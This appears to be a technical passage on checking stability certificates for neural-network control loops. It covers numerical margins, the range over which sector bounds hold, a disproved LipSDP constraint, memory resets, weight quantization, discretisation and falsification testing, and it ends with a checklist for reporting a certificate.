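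Sum-of-squares certificates, which prove that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares, need an extra check because the solver satisfies their equations only approximately. Roux bounds the largest error δ in the coefficients, then checks that the solver's s × s matrix stays positive semidefinite when sδ is subtracted from each diagonal entry. This check often fails unless the problem given to the solver already includes that margin. *Computer-assisted proofs for Lyapunov stability via Sums of Squares certificates* (2020) describes a related approach that perturbs the polynomial first to absorb the numerical errors.

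Higher numerical precision helps when margins are tiny. For a problem in sphere packing, *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) uses a solver with 200 bits of precision, about 60 decimal digits. The paper then searches for a large λ such that the solution minus λ times the identity still has a Cholesky factor, and converts that factor to fractions.

Proof assistants can check the checking program as well. Roux's library ValidSDP, written with Érik Martin-Dorel, takes candidates from an untrusted solver and verifies them in the proof assistant Rocq. In its example, the library takes 0.46 seconds to prove that a polynomial more than 80 lines long is never negative. Verifying the solver itself is harder. *Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* (2026) presents a solver in the programming language Rust, with a machine-checked proof generated by the language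 model Claude. But the proof treats basic floating-point operations as exact and doesn't cover convergence, so the solver's output still needs to be checked.

### Whether the bounds hold where the proof uses them

An exact solution of the LMI proves nothing about the real loop if one of its constraints is false for that loop. In their nonlinear pendulum task, Gu and colleagues treat θ − sin θ as an unknown block in the sector from 0 to 0.41. They state this bound for angles within 1.4 radians (80 degrees), and it holds up to about 1.68 radians but not beyond. When the pendulum hangs straight down, θ − sin θ equals θ, which exceeds 0.41θ. The theorem's claim about every starting state must therefore be limited to a region.

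The same P can supply one. As long as the angle stays in range, V does not rise. On the set V ≤ c, the largest angle is the square root of c(P⁻¹)₁₁, where (P⁻¹)₁₁ is the entry of P⁻¹ for the angle. Choosing

c = 1.4² / (P⁻¹)₁₁

therefore keeps every trajectory that starts in the set within 1.4 radians. The theorem's own bound gives a rougher answer. If cond(P) were 100, the state could grow at most tenfold, so the claim would cover starts with ‖x(0)‖ up to 0.14. With ρ = 1, as in this task, even the repaired claim guarantees only that the pendulum stays near upright.

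Another repair is to use a bound that holds at every angle. The sector from 0 to 1.22 contains θ − sin θ for all θ. If the LMI also holds with 1.22 in place of 0.41, the certificate for the model does not have to be limited to a region, although a certificate for a real motor with limited torque still does.

The same test applies to every quantity with an assumed range, including neuron inputs, commands that may saturate and plant states. It compares the largest value of each quantity on the certified ellipsoid, computed as in the containment condition, with the assumed limit. A learned Lyapunov function needs more care because it may also take low values in a separate region outside the checked set, and the state of a discrete-time loop could jump there in one step. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* therefore uses a larger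 outer region that contains every one-step successor of the checked states.

A constraint can also be false at any range. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that uses an LMI to bound how strongly a network can amplify changes in its input. Its most accurate version linked neurons that share an activation function. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved that version with a network of two tanh neurons:

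f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

Between −π/2 and π/2, the function f stays within 0.0843 of the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. But the LMI was feasible for any positive bound on the slope, however small. Because both neurons have the same input weight, the false constraint required their outputs to change equally, even though their biases differ. Under that constraint, f would be constant.

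The same mistake can "certify" an unstable control loop. Consider

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2 tanh(x) − 2(tanh(x + 2) − tanh(2))

The earlier proof for two identical neurons still works if it uses the false constraint, and checking it in exact arithmetic reveals no error. But the linearized loop multiplies x by 2.36 at every step. Running the eigenvalue check at the resting point would have revealed this instability immediately.

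None of the works discussed here reports that a published LMI certificate for a neural control loop was later disproved. Few people may have tried to disprove one, and papers often leave out the numbers needed to do so.

### The memory at the start

Gu and colleagues state their bound in terms of ‖x(0)‖ alone, which requires ξ(0) = 0. A warm start breaks this assumption, for example when an engineer preloads the memory so that the command doesn't jump when the network takes over from another controller. In the two-state loop, starting at x = 0 and ξ = 1, the published bound implies that x stays at zero, but x is 0.2 after one step. The bound in the joint state remains valid. For a regional certificate, the pair (x(0), ξ(0)) must lie in the ellipsoid.

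A reset during operation counts as a new start, with the plant wherever it happens to be. Take the unstable plant from the earlier sections:

x⁺ = 1.2x − ξ, ξ⁺ = tanh(0.8x − 0.6ξ)

The state x = 3.1, ξ = 0.9 lies inside the certified region V ≤ 9.43. Resetting the controller's memory ξ to zero raises V from 8.9 to 14.8, so the certificate no longer applies. The loop happens to recover from one reset. But if a fault clears the memory at three successive steps, x climbs to 3.72, then 4.46, and the loop diverges. Even a global certificate doesn't cover repeated resets, because each one can raise V again. If the memory were cleared at every step, this plant would receive no command.

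### The loop that actually runs

Deployment often changes the weights, for example by storing them in 8 bits. The simplest way to recheck the certificate is to rebuild A, B and C from the stored weights and repeat the Cholesky test with the old P and Λ. The test is likely to pass if the original margin was large. In the two-state example, rounding all the controller's weights to the nearest quarter changes −0.9 to −1, 0.2 to 0.25 and 0.4 to 0.5, and the certificate with P = I and λ = 1 still holds. A certificate with a margin of 10⁻⁶ would rarely hold after such rounding, and one would have to run the solver again.

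Rounded signals need separate treatment. Suppose the device stores the output of tanh in steps of 1/64. If it rounds to the nearest step, an input of 0.01 gives 0.0156, which is larger than the input and so outside the sector. Rounding towards zero keeps the output inside. Coarse sensor readings add an error that doesn't vanish at the equilibrium, so the loop settles near the equilibrium instead of converging to it.

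The time step is also part of the model. Gu and colleagues approximate the pendulum's motion over 0.02 seconds by multiplying its current rate of change by 0.02. For the linearized pendulum without control, this multiplies the fast, decaying part of the motion by 0.71 per step, but the exact factor is 0.75. Using the matrix exponential instead removes this error for a linear plant. If the discrete model is exact and the controller holds each command constant until the next tick, convergence at the ticks implies convergence between them. An obstacle check still needs the extra margin described earlier.

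Units are also worth checking. The same paper gives the pendulum's command in tenths of a newton-metre, but the coefficients in its model fit a command in newton-metres. Anyone connecting the controller to a motor would have to find out which unit is correct, because using the wrong one changes the loop's gain tenfold.

The certificate covers delay and saturation only if the model or one of its error bounds includes them. The paper's pendulum model includes neither. Training in the paper ends any trajectory whose angle exceeds 0.15 radians. If the deployed software clips the angle measurement at that limit, the clipping is also a saturation and needs to be included.

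### Trying to break the claim

A single simulated trajectory can refute a certificate, but simulation can't prove one. The most informative starting states lie on the edge of the certified region, with the memory at its real initial value. One should record V at every step as well as whether the loop converges, because errors show up sooner in V. At each step, V must be at most ρ² times its previous value. If the proof uses constraints that link successive steps, V must instead never exceed its starting value.

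Each test should run twice, once on the model used in the proof and once on the most realistic simulator available. A violation on the proof's model means the certificate or its implementation is wrong. If the violation occurs only in the realistic simulator, the proof's model leaves something out.

Random starts can easily miss a small set of bad states. If the loop diverges from 0.1% of the region, 1,000 random runs miss it with a probability of 37%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring this down to 5%. A directed search is more efficient. It looks for the state in the region that maximises

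V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ)

and any positive value refutes the claimed decrease. The gradient search that Yang and colleagues use in training works this way, but such a search can stop at a local maximum and miss the worst state. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) finds the states with the largest violation by mixed-integer programming, which takes more computation.

### What a report of a certificate should state

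- The plant model, with its units, time step and method of discretisation, and the network's weights as stored on the device
- The joint equilibrium and the largest eigenvalue of the linearized loop
- P and Λ in full precision, and the certified rate ρ
- Every constraint used, with the range on which it holds and the largest value the signal takes in the certified region
- The certified set of plant states, and the initial memory it assumes
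- The margin of the LMI with P scaled so that its smallest eigenvalue is 1, and the arithmetic used to check it
- The delays, saturations, rounding and resets that the proof covers, and those it leaves out
- The number of simulated starts, how they were chosen, and the largest value of V(ζ⁺) − ρ²V(ζ) that a directed search found
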